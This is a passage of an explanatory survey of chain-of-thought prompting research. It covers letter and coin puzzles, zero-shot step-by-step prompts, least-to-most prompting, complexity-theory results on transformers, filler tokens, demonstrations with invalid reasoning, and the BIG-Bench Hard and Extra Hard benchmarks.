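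| Puzzle | PaLM 8 | PaLM 62 | LaMDA 137 | PaLM 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 2 words | 2.6 → 18.8 | 6.8 → 85.0 | 5.8 → 77.5 | 7.6 → 99.4 |
| Letters, 3 words | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 59.6 | 0.0 → 34.4 | 0.2 → 94.8 |
| Letters, 4 words | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 13.4 | 0.0 → 13.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| Coin, 2 people | 60.0 → 74.4 | 91.4 → 96.8 | 49.0 → 99.6 | 98.1 → 100.0 |
| Coin, 3 people | 47.3 → 57.1 | 43.9 → 91.0 | 50.7 → 91.0 | 49.3 → 98.6 |
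| Coin, 4 people | 50.9 → 51.8 | 38.3 → 72.4 | 49.1 → 74.5 | 54.8 → 90.2 |

Guessing gets about 50% on the coin puzzle and almost nothing on the letter puzzle. With two people and a coin, the largest PaLM model did almost as well without written steps as with them. Two people can flip or not flip in only four combinations, and the eight demonstrations include all four, so the model could have answered by finding the matching demonstration. With three people, no demonstration matches, and accuracy without written steps fell to chance.

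The written steps carried over imperfectly to longer puzzles. The largest PaLM solved 63% of the four-word names. It would have solved about 99% if it had made mistakes at the same rate per letter as on two-word names. Most of the drop therefore came from the length itself, perhaps because the model had to extend a pattern that always stopped after two words.

From the arithmetic results, Wei and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought helps only models with around 100 billion weights, and that smaller models write fluent but illogical steps. The change was more gradual on the letter puzzle, where the 62-billion-weight PaLM model already solved 85% of the two-word names. Wei and colleagues called these puzzles "toy tasks" because the demonstrations give the complete method and the model only has to repeat it with new names. The small models still failed, probably because they could not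 reliably do the individual steps, such as spelling a name or copying the right letter.

Even LaMDA 137 made such mistakes. It once wrote that the last letter of "Friedman" is "m". In a coin puzzle where neither Kristian nor Dallas flipped the coin, it wrote that Kristian did. Both times, the rest of the chain followed correctly from the mistake. The answer to a coin puzzle depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so two mistakes about who flipped the coin can cancel out. A correct answer to a coin puzzle is therefore weaker evidence of correct steps than a correct answer to a letter puzzle.

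The wording of the steps also mattered more than the near-perfect scores suggest. Three of the authors independently wrote chains for the same demonstrations. On two-person coin puzzles, LaMDA 137 got 99.6% with one author's chains, 77.5% with another's and 71.4% with the third's. The order of the demonstrations also made a large difference. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two authors could not write a chain that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Failure with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do a task.

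### Equations, dots and late reasoning

A chain of thought changes several things at once. It gives the model more tokens to compute with, translates the question into a simpler form, and may bring relevant knowledge to mind. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three altered prompts, mainly on arithmetic word problems:

- In the equation-only version, the model wrote an equation before the answer but no sentences.
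- In the dots version, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation.
- In the late version, it gave the answer and then the reasoning.

The table gives the results for LaMDA 137. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, and MAWPS is an easier collection. Wei and colleagues also tested the last two versions on last-letter problems with two-word names and coin-flip problems with two people.

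| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Full chain, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

The late version is the most informative of the three. Its demonstrations contain the same reasoning as the full version, and the only difference is that the model writes its own steps after the answer, too late to affect it. Accuracy fell to the level of direct answering or below, so the benefit comes from writing the steps before the answer, and seeing a worked method in the prompt helps little on its own.

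Equations helped on the easier collection, where a problem translates almost directly into a sum, but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When the model wrote only an equation, it gave 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. When it wrote sentences, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9.

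Wei and colleagues took the result for dots as a sign that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. However, a model trained on ordinary text gets no practice at using a row of dots for anything, so the experiment could not rule out that a model might learn to use them.

### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues had written their demonstrations by hand. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues showed that asking text-davinci-002 to reason, without any demonstrations, was often enough. They tested it on 500 letter puzzles with four-word names and 500 coin puzzles with four people. The request raised accuracy on the letter puzzles from 0.2% to 57.6%. On the coin puzzles, accuracy was 91.4% with the request and either 12.8% or 53.8% without it, depending on how the prompt asked for the answer. On puzzles about three objects that people swap, accuracy rose from 31.3%, about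 chance, to 52.4%.

The prompt contained no worked puzzle, so the model must have learned from its training text how to track a coin or take a name apart. The demonstrations in the earlier experiments therefore probably mostly led the models to use methods they already had, as one example seemed to do when GPT-3 was given distorted words.

To find out how much the exact phrase mattered, Kojima and colleagues compared 16 of them on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith:

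| Phrase before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |

"First," worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", although it doesn't tell the model to think. It makes a list of steps the natural continuation, which seems to be what the successful phrases have in common. Worked examples of the wrong kind were much less useful. Accuracy on the same arithmetic problems was only 27.0% when the examples came from a multiple-choice commonsense test.

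The zero-shot method had its own typical errors. The model sometimes reached the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one, or it only rephrased the question. Written steps also did not raise accuracy on commonsense questions. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned, reasonably, that the car would be in a child's room and the room in a house, but it then chose "house" over the expected and more natural answer, "child's room".

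### Longer lists of words

The drop on longer names raised the question of whether a better prompt could teach a procedure that works at any length. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested this with lists of 4 to 12 words in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the first stage of their method, a prompt demonstrates how to break a list into shorter ones, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. In the second stage, the model solves these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next.

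Ordinary chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts both contain demonstrations with two and three words. In the ordinary version, the steps for three words find the last letters "k", "e" and "g" and join them at the end. In the least-to-most version, the steps start from the answer for two words, "ke", and add "g". This demonstrates an operation that the model can repeat for a list of any length.

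The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on 500 lists of each length.

| Words in the list | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

A list of 12 words requires 11 joins. If errors are independent, a model that gets 74% of such lists right with least-to-most prompting makes each join correctly about 97% of the time. The same calculation for four words gives 98%, so the errors look like a small, nearly constant risk at each join. For the ordinary chain of thought, a similar estimate per word falls from 96% with four words to 91% with twelve, which fits a method whose last step has to gather more letters as the list grows.

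The mistakes Zhou and colleagues found support this reading. The model rarely got a last letter wrong, but it dropped or repeated letters when joining them, for example by turning "dte" and "w" into "dte". Using eight demonstrations instead of two raised the accuracy of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on 12 words only to 38.4%.

An even larger gap appeared on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions (jump, look, look, look). On commands whose action sequences were longer than those in the training set, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Specialised systems had needed over 15,000 training examples to do well.

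Much of the credit for these results belongs to the people who designed the prompts, because they had already found a way to divide each puzzle into identical small steps. Few puzzles can be divided this way. On planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which the model restacks blocks, prompts that demonstrated a procedure often failed on larger cases.

### Coins and swapped objects by hand

The coin puzzle shows how written steps get around the limit set by a fixed stack of layers. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if person i flips the coin and 0 otherwise, and let s<sub>i</sub> be 0 for heads and 1 for tails after that person's turn. The coin starts at s<sub>0</sub> = 0, and then:

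s<sub>i</sub> = (s<sub>i−1</sub> + x<sub>i</sub>) mod 2

If a coin starts heads up and four people in turn flip it, leave it, flip it and flip it, it goes to tails, stays there, returns to heads and ends at tails. Someone who writes down the side after each turn only needs the last result and the next person's action. A network that answers without writing these steps has to get from the whole list of actions to the answer within its fixed number of layers.

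This calculation, called parity, has a shortcut. The order of the flips does not matter, so a network can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd. The coin demonstrations by Wei and colleagues also count the flips instead of following the coin from one person to the next.

Swapped objects offer no such shortcut. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each hold a ball and then make three swaps:

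| After | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green |
| Ana and Ben swap | blue | red | green |
| Ben and Carla swap | blue | green | red |
| Ana and Carla swap | red | green | blue |

If Ben and Carla swap first and the other two swaps follow in the same order, Ana ends up with the blue ball instead of the red one, so counting how often each pair swapped is not enough. Each swap is a permutation (a rearrangement), and solving the puzzle means composing them in order.

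A network can still save time by working in parallel, combining neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combining those in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 swaps this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed, so a network that works this way will run out of layers if the list is long enough. Writing the positions after every swap removes the problem, since each new token needs only one more small update.

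### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory makes the difference between the two puzzles precise. The class AC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC<sup>0</sup> also allows gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. These gates make it possible to count, so parity is in TC<sup>0</sup>. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC<sup>0</sup>. Composing swaps of five objects is probably in neither class, because it is in TC<sup>0</sup> only if TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>, a class that contains it, and most theorists doubt that. The problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> for three or four objects, so the three-object puzzles that Kojima and colleagues used are not hard in this sense.

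Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that stores each number in a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup> when it answers directly, so no such transformer can track a coin through arbitrarily many flips. If the same kind of transformer writes T steps before answering, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Intuitively, the model can write the value of one gate per token and look back at the values it needs for the next.

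They also trained transformers to compose permutations, square numbers repeatedly and work out the output of a logic circuit. Written steps raised accuracy greatly, especially in networks with few layers. However, their positive theorem makes the generous assumption that the network's internal lists of numbers can lengthen slowly as the input grows, so it describes a family of networks for different input lengths more than a single model.

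Merrill and Sabharwal asked how many steps are necessary. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they compared transformers with ordinary computation for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None | They cannot simulate every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time |
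| About log n | They still cannot decide whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Proportional to n | They can simulate every finite automaton |
| Polynomial in n | They can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The negative results depend on standard but unproved assumptions about complexity classes. A coin can be modeled as a finite automaton with 2 states, three swapped objects as one with 6, and five as one with 120, so all of these puzzles can be solved in a number of steps proportional to their length.

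A more general form of the result, as *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives it, covers any number of steps r(n):

TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(r(n)² + n²)

TIME(r(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about r(n) operations. CoT(r(n)) is the set that a transformer solves in about r(n) written steps, and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer therefore needs at most about as many written steps as a Turing machine needs operations, but the machine can reproduce the work of a long chain in roughly the square of the chain's length. In the proof of the first part, the transformer imitates the machine. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the tokens record the machine's state and what it wrote, and the network adds up past movements to find the machine's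 current place on the tape.

These theorems assume an idealised transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, numerical precision increases with the length of the text, and attention is split equally among the best-matching tokens, which real attention only approximates. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

More importantly, the theorems do not imply that training finds the right weights or that a prompt brings them into use. They also have little bearing on short puzzles. PaLM 540 could not answer coin puzzles with three people directly, but it had enough layers to do so, since the two-layer networks of He and colleagues could follow about 8 rotations. It had not learned to track three flips in a single pass, and something other than a shortage of layers must explain why written steps helped it so much.

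### Facts that rarely occur together

One candidate is the training text. In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Prystawski and colleagues argue that steps help because text is local, meaning that it tends to mention closely related things together and distant ones apart. Their example is the climate of France's capital. A model might be able to answer directly, but it is more likely to succeed if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training text often links France with Paris and Paris with an oceanic climate. The same idea as a formula is:

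p(climate | capital of France) = Σ<sub>city</sub> p(climate | city) × p(city | capital of France)

To estimate the left side directly, a model needs text that connects the two ends. Both factors on the right are much easier to learn because each connects things that occur together. A written step lets the model use these two connections one after the other.

The explanation fits the letter puzzle well, because hardly any text pairs "Amy Brown" with "yn", but plenty of text shows how each name is spelled. It may also explain why a model with enough layers for three coin flips still needed to write them out, since people explaining a count usually go through it one item at a time. It is less convincing for long series of swaps, where the number of operations would limit a model whatever its training text contained. The two explanations are compatible, and which matters more probably depends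 on the length of the puzzle.

The two explanations make different predictions about text without content. Dots might work as well as words if a model only needs more computation, but they should not help if it needs the intermediate fact. Pfau and colleagues, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), found that small transformers can learn to use dots in place of steps on some number puzzles, but only with suitable training. When the training mixed dots with chains whose steps depended on earlier results, the dots did not improve performance on puzzles of length 12 and 14. One model scored above 95% at length 10, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

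Large models have since become able to use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five demonstrations that themselves contained filler:

| Task | Model | Filler | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 50 dots | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Adding two facts | Kimi K2 | Counting to 50 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
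| Finding a letter's position in two linked steps | DeepSeek V3 | Dots or counting | 61% | 70% |

Filler before the question did not help. This makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, because it cannot do so before the question appears. The study also cites similar gains for the reasoning models Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

So Wei and colleagues' 2022 conclusion about dots was right for their models but not for all models. The gains from dots are still small compared with the 70 points or more that real steps added on two-word names. Theory gives a reason to expect this. A row of dots gives a model more places to compute in parallel, which could help it recall two facts at once. But a dot, unlike a written step, does not carry a result from one forward pass to the next.

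### When long chains make things worse

The theorems suggest that written steps should help most on puzzles that need long sequences of operations, and early evidence from prompting supported this. Wei and colleagues found that a chain of thought tripled the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, from 15.6% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on problems with a single operation, from 90.9% to 88.8%.

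A recent Harvard study found almost the reverse. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong and Ege Çakar describe a dataset of over 23 million logic statements. Some parts contain many varied problems that take only a few steps, which they liken to a round loaf. Others contain problems with little variety that each take many steps, like a baguette. They compared models that write a chain of thought with models that give only the answer.

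*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder models, traces tended to help on the broad, shallow problems, particularly in larger models. On the narrow, deep ones, direct answering was better, by as much as 50 percentage points for the model with 7 billion weights. Tong and Çakar suggest that traces help a model generalise across diverse problems, but that a long trace dilutes the information the model needs to answer correctly.

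This does not contradict the theorems, which concern a transformer that carries out every step perfectly. A real model makes mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps. At the 97% accuracy per join estimated for least-to-most prompting, a chain of 100 steps would be free of errors only about 5% of the time. A model that answers directly avoids this risk if it can find a pattern that reveals the answer, which is most likely when the problems vary little. High accuracy from direct answering may therefore reflect a good shortcut more than an ability to do the long calculation.

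When the researchers replayed the traces in Lean, a program that checks proofs, they found that some correct answers came with invalid steps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had tested whether a prompt could draw out a method without changing the model's weights, whereas the Harvard study compared models built to answer in different ways. Its 50-point gap is therefore not an estimate of the effect of removing "Let's think step by step" from a prompt.

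## BIG-Bench Hard: what the worked examples contribute

Demonstrations with written steps greatly raised accuracy on the coin and letter puzzles, but those puzzles are poorly suited to finding out why, because every step has nearly the same wording and a demonstration therefore has few distinct parts to study separately. BIG-Bench Hard, which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled in 2022, is more varied. It consists of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models.

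Suzgun and colleagues chose the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks by dropping those that had no human scores, those that a program could not grade by multiple choice or exact match, and those on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*). Many of the remaining tasks are small puzzles, such as putting objects in order from a few clues, tracking objects as people swap them, or working out who is lying from statements like "Vina says Jerry tells the truth." The rest test things like sarcasm and taste in films.

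The standard prompt contains three demonstrations from the same task. With direct answering, OpenAI's Codex (code-davinci-002) averaged 56.6%. Adding a chain of thought to the demonstrations raised its average to 73.9%, and it beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. PaLM 540B improved from 52.3% to 65.2% and beat the average human rater on 10 tasks. Human raters averaged 67.7% overall, and the best averaged about 94%.

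These averages hide large differences between tasks. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) gives separate scores for Flan-PaLM 540B, a version of PaLM with further training in following instructions:

| Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a list | 55.6% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 0.4% | 32.8% |
| Putting seven objects in order | 54.0% | 49.6% |
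| Choosing the funniest misspelling of a name | 80.8% | 63.2% |

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed the same split in Codex's results. Its high average came from large gains on the algorithmic tasks, while its scores on many of the language tasks rose little or fell.

### Demonstrations with the wrong answers

These gains may come from the model learning from correct examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a text is positive or negative. They used six language models, the largest being GPT-3, and usually gave them 16 demonstrations. In one condition, they replaced the answer in each demonstration with a random choice from the possible answers.

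Random answers in the demonstrations lowered accuracy by an average of only 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations. Other changes to the demonstrations often did more harm. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered the score by 3 to 16 points in most model configurations. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer in the usual way. Demonstrations with only questions or only answers were mostly no better than none.

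Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the models the kind of text, the possible answers and how the two were laid out. The result has limits, because when there are only two possible answers, about half of the random ones are correct. When every answer was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification. More importantly, the models had already learned what a positive review looks like, whereas in a puzzle with an invented rule, such as an ARC grid, the pairing of inputs and outputs is the only evidence of the rule. Min and colleagues accept that artificial tasks may depend more on correct answers.

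### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) instead damaged the reasoning in the demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 problems. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The table shows this demonstration in five of the conditions.

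| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Steps for Leah's problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4% |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Valid steps in a scrambled order | They eat 74 chocolates before the text says how many there were | 23.1% |
| Steps for another problem | 19 + 31 = 50 and 50 − 29 = 21, about the length of someone's hair | 11.0% |

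The invalid steps use an unexplained 6 and do not lead to the answer. The model still solved most of the problems it could solve with valid demonstrations, and it did not copy the invalid reasoning. When its answers were correct, its steps were almost always valid, and it made the same kinds of errors as with valid demonstrations.

Wang, Min and colleagues say that with invalid demonstrations the model kept 80–90% of its performance under various measures. That figure includes the 15.4% that the model got without any steps. Above that baseline, invalid demonstrations preserved about 73% of the gain in correct answers. The remaining loss is too large to be noise. Of the 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with the valid demonstrations and 62 with the invalid ones. So validity helped, but less than keeping the steps in order and on the subject.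 The last row of the table somewhat overstates the importance of the subject, because those demonstrations also ended in the wrong answer.

Critics objected that such experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore wrote invalid chains for all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and tested them on Codex. Here are the valid and invalid versions of one demonstration, in which the puzzle is to find the value of "not ((not not True))".

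| Part | Valid demonstration | Invalid demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Brackets come first, then "not", "and" and "or" | The same |
| Inner expression | "not not True" equals "not False", which is True | English forbids multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True" |
| Whole expression | This leaves "not True" | By the same logic, "not (not True)" becomes "not True" |
| Answer | False | False |

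Averaged over all tasks, the invalid demonstrations did almost as well as the valid ones, and both beat direct answering. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in at least three of the original prompts for BIG-Bench Hard. One gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183. Suzgun and colleagues, who wrote the prompts, confirmed the errors, but the prompts had still raised accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues call the invalid reasoning completely illogical, which is an overstatement. The invalid demonstration above keeps the correct rules of precedence, simplifies the expression from the inside out, and ends with a correct step and the correct answer, so a model could learn a good deal from it about how to lay out a solution. The test also used only one model and one invalid version of each demonstration.

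Training appears to follow a similar pattern. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports on a model trained on long solutions. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps in those solutions damaged the result far more than errors inside the steps did.

### Format or ability

These experiments have two common readings. Demonstrations may only show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like, or they may prompt it to use a reasoning ability that it already has but does not use when it answers directly. In either case the model does not learn how to reason from three or eight examples, since it could hardly have learned valid arithmetic from the invalid steps in the Leah example.

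The results from 2022 do not fit the reading that demonstrations only fix the format of the answer. On that reading, demonstrations should not improve accuracy when the grader can read every answer. In the table on Leah's problem, the prompts in both of the first two conditions showed text-davinci-002 the answer format, but its accuracy tripled when the demonstrations included steps. "Format" explains this gain only if the word covers the layout of the whole solution, with steps before the answer, and for these models that layout brought out the ability. Asking the models to think step by step had much the same effect without any demonstrations.

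Demonstrations sometimes teach a method, which neither reading accounts for. Codex joined the last letters of the words in long lists far more reliably after least-to-most demonstrations than after ordinary chain-of-thought ones. Both prompts were valid and in a readable format, but they showed different procedures. An experiment on school arithmetic can't detect this kind of learning, since the model can already carry out the procedure. Wang, Min and colleagues make a related point when they call for tests on tasks about which models have less prior knowledge.

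Demonstrations can also teach something nobody intended, for example that the correct option is always "A".

### Newer models need fewer demonstrations

If demonstrations mainly prompt a model to use an ability it already has, they should become less useful once developers train models to use that ability without them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found this in mathematics, after first identifying a flaw in the grading. The prompt told the model to put its answer in a marked box, but common evaluation programs took the last number in the output as the answer. Without demonstrations, the programs often picked the wrong number. Demonstrations led the model to end with its answer, so they appeared to improve its reasoning.

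After Cheng and colleagues corrected the grading, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models generally did at least as well with no demonstrations as with eight, when both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Better demonstrations, written by DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen model, seldom beat the zero-shot prompt either. Replacing every word of the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference in most cases, which suggests that the models largely made little use of them. But older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained substantially from demonstrations after the correction, as did the very small LLaMA3.2-1B, so for those models the demonstrations did more than make answers readable.

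*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on BIG-Bench Hard and fixed how answers were extracted. It then trained a copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 418 kinds of puzzle that another language model had written.

| Model | No demonstrations | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9% | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| The same model after training on puzzles | 75.2% | 71.9% | 73.2% |

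Demonstrations therefore added 4.5 points on puzzles for a model from the family that gained nothing from them in mathematics. Developers train models heavily on school mathematics and probably much less on puzzles about liars or shuffled objects, so demonstrations may have had more to add on the puzzles. After the extra training, the model did best without demonstrations. He, Weir and colleagues suggest that copying the style of the demonstrations can be less effective than reasoning in the model's own way. The training puzzles were also based partly on keywords from BIG-Bench Hard, so the trained model may not have needed demonstrations to introduce the tasks.

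A test from May 2026 covers several generations of models. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, used logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The prompts contained either no demonstrations or eight with reasoning. In a further condition, the researchers added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers correct. These are results for the hardest puzzles:

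| Model | No demonstrations | Eight | Eight with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The larger models from 2024 gained about 16 points from demonstrations, while the models from 2026 gained at most 5 and sometimes lost a little. Part of the earlier gain may again come from the grading, because the program fell back on the first letter that looked like an option when it could not find an answer in the requested format. Demonstrations may also have shown the models when to answer "uncertain", which the puzzle leaves partly to the reader. The irrelevant facts made every model in the table slightly worse, even though the demonstrations were still correct,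 and the smallest Llama ended up below its zero-shot score. Qiu and colleagues switched off the long reasoning of the Qwen3.5 models, so the results for that family show how ordinary prompting has changed but not how reasoning models perform.

### When demonstrations hurt reasoning models

DeepSeek warned in its 2025 paper on R1 that few-shot prompts could lower the model's accuracy, and it evaluated R1 without them. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, asked whether the demonstrations were too poor for such a capable model. They gave five smaller reasoning models long solutions written by R1, choosing those most similar to each test question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to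 8 points. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the exact sizes of those drops are uncertain, but every model got worse on both tests.

In one of their examples, the demonstration concerned a problem in which no two neighbouring items may appear together, and it listed the forbidden pairs. In the test question, someone chooses chairs from a row so that no chosen chair has a chosen chair on both sides, which allows two in a row but not three. The model should have reused the method of listing forbidden patterns, but it copied the rule against neighbouring pairs and solved the wrong puzzle. In other cases, the model copied whole steps because the demonstration and the test question shared a phrase such as "digits 1–8".

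The harm is partly reversible. Wang, Liang and colleagues had models compare the demonstration's problem with the new one, write down which strategies carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration's solution. With this method, the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48%. The demonstrations contained something useful, but the models had trouble separating it from the details.

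*Absurd World* (2026) tests models on puzzles that alter the rules of familiar situations. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all the puzzles without demonstrations and 88–98% with demonstrations, depending on the rules. Most other models in the study also did worse with demonstrations, though Qwen2.5 72B stayed close to perfect.

Asking for a chain of thought has also become less useful. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the request on hard science questions. It modestly raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models, but made some of them fail on questions they otherwise got right. Reasoning models took longer to answer and gained little or nothing, as one would expect of models that already write out their reasoning without being asked. OpenAI advises against making such requests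 of its reasoning models.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on conclusions that hold by default, such as that a particular bird can fly because birds generally do. Among models that scored above 75% zero-shot, chain-of-thought prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points, though the effect varied widely. Demonstrations helped weaker models, adding 29 points for the smallest Llama 2, but made little difference to most of the strong ones.

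Demonstrations remain important for base models, which have learned to predict text but have little or no training in following instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of demonstrations can substantially change one such model's scores, and that longer worked solutions generally help on a standard mathematics test. It uses no demonstrations on harder problems, because they can limit how long the model reasons. This fits the view that training after the base stage now does most of what demonstrations did in 2022.

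### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) also describes flaws in the older benchmark. Eight of its 23 tasks offer only two possible answers, and some puzzles have shortcuts. In one task, the solver names the shape drawn by a series of commands, and the answer is "triangle" whenever three of the commands draw a line.

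The researchers replaced each task with a harder one that tests similar skills, and kept revising it until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. Lengthening the true-or-false expressions made no difference, because the model wrote a line of Python that would evaluate them. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which a program cannot evaluate by itself. They made other tasks longer or added distractions, such as irrelevant clues in a set of zebra puzzles. The new puzzles are on average about six times as long as the originals.

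| Task | What makes the new version harder | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | Some terms are sentences or sums | 22.5% | 55.5% | 67.0% |
| Shuffled objects | Many more swaps, some given only by reference to earlier ones | 14.0% | 6.0% | 49.5% |
| Web of lies | More steps, and some people's honesty may remain unknown | 14.5% | 29.5% | 43.0% |
| Word sorting | The alphabet has a new order, or the solver must find a mistake in a sort | 22.0% | 68.0% | 77.5% |
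| Sarcasm | Three exchanges to judge at once | 38.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |

For the overall score, Kazemi and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which punishes a model for failing badly at any task. If a<sub>i</sub> is the percentage correct on task i, then:

score = 23 / Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/(a<sub>i</sub> + 1)

The added 1 prevents division by zero. DeepSeek-R1's arithmetic mean over the tasks was about 35%, but it scored zero on two of them, which pulled its harmonic mean down to 6.8%. Such low scores mostly arose when a model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer, so they reflect the length of its reasoning more than the quality. The best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a harmonic mean of 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, o3-mini at its highest setting, had one of 44.8%.

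Those results date from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models. Scores may well have risen as much since then as they have on ARC-AGI-2. Small models have improved less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that He, Weir and colleagues trained on puzzles answered 14.3% of the questions correctly, up from 11.2% before training. Always giving the most common answer to each task would have scored 13.1%.

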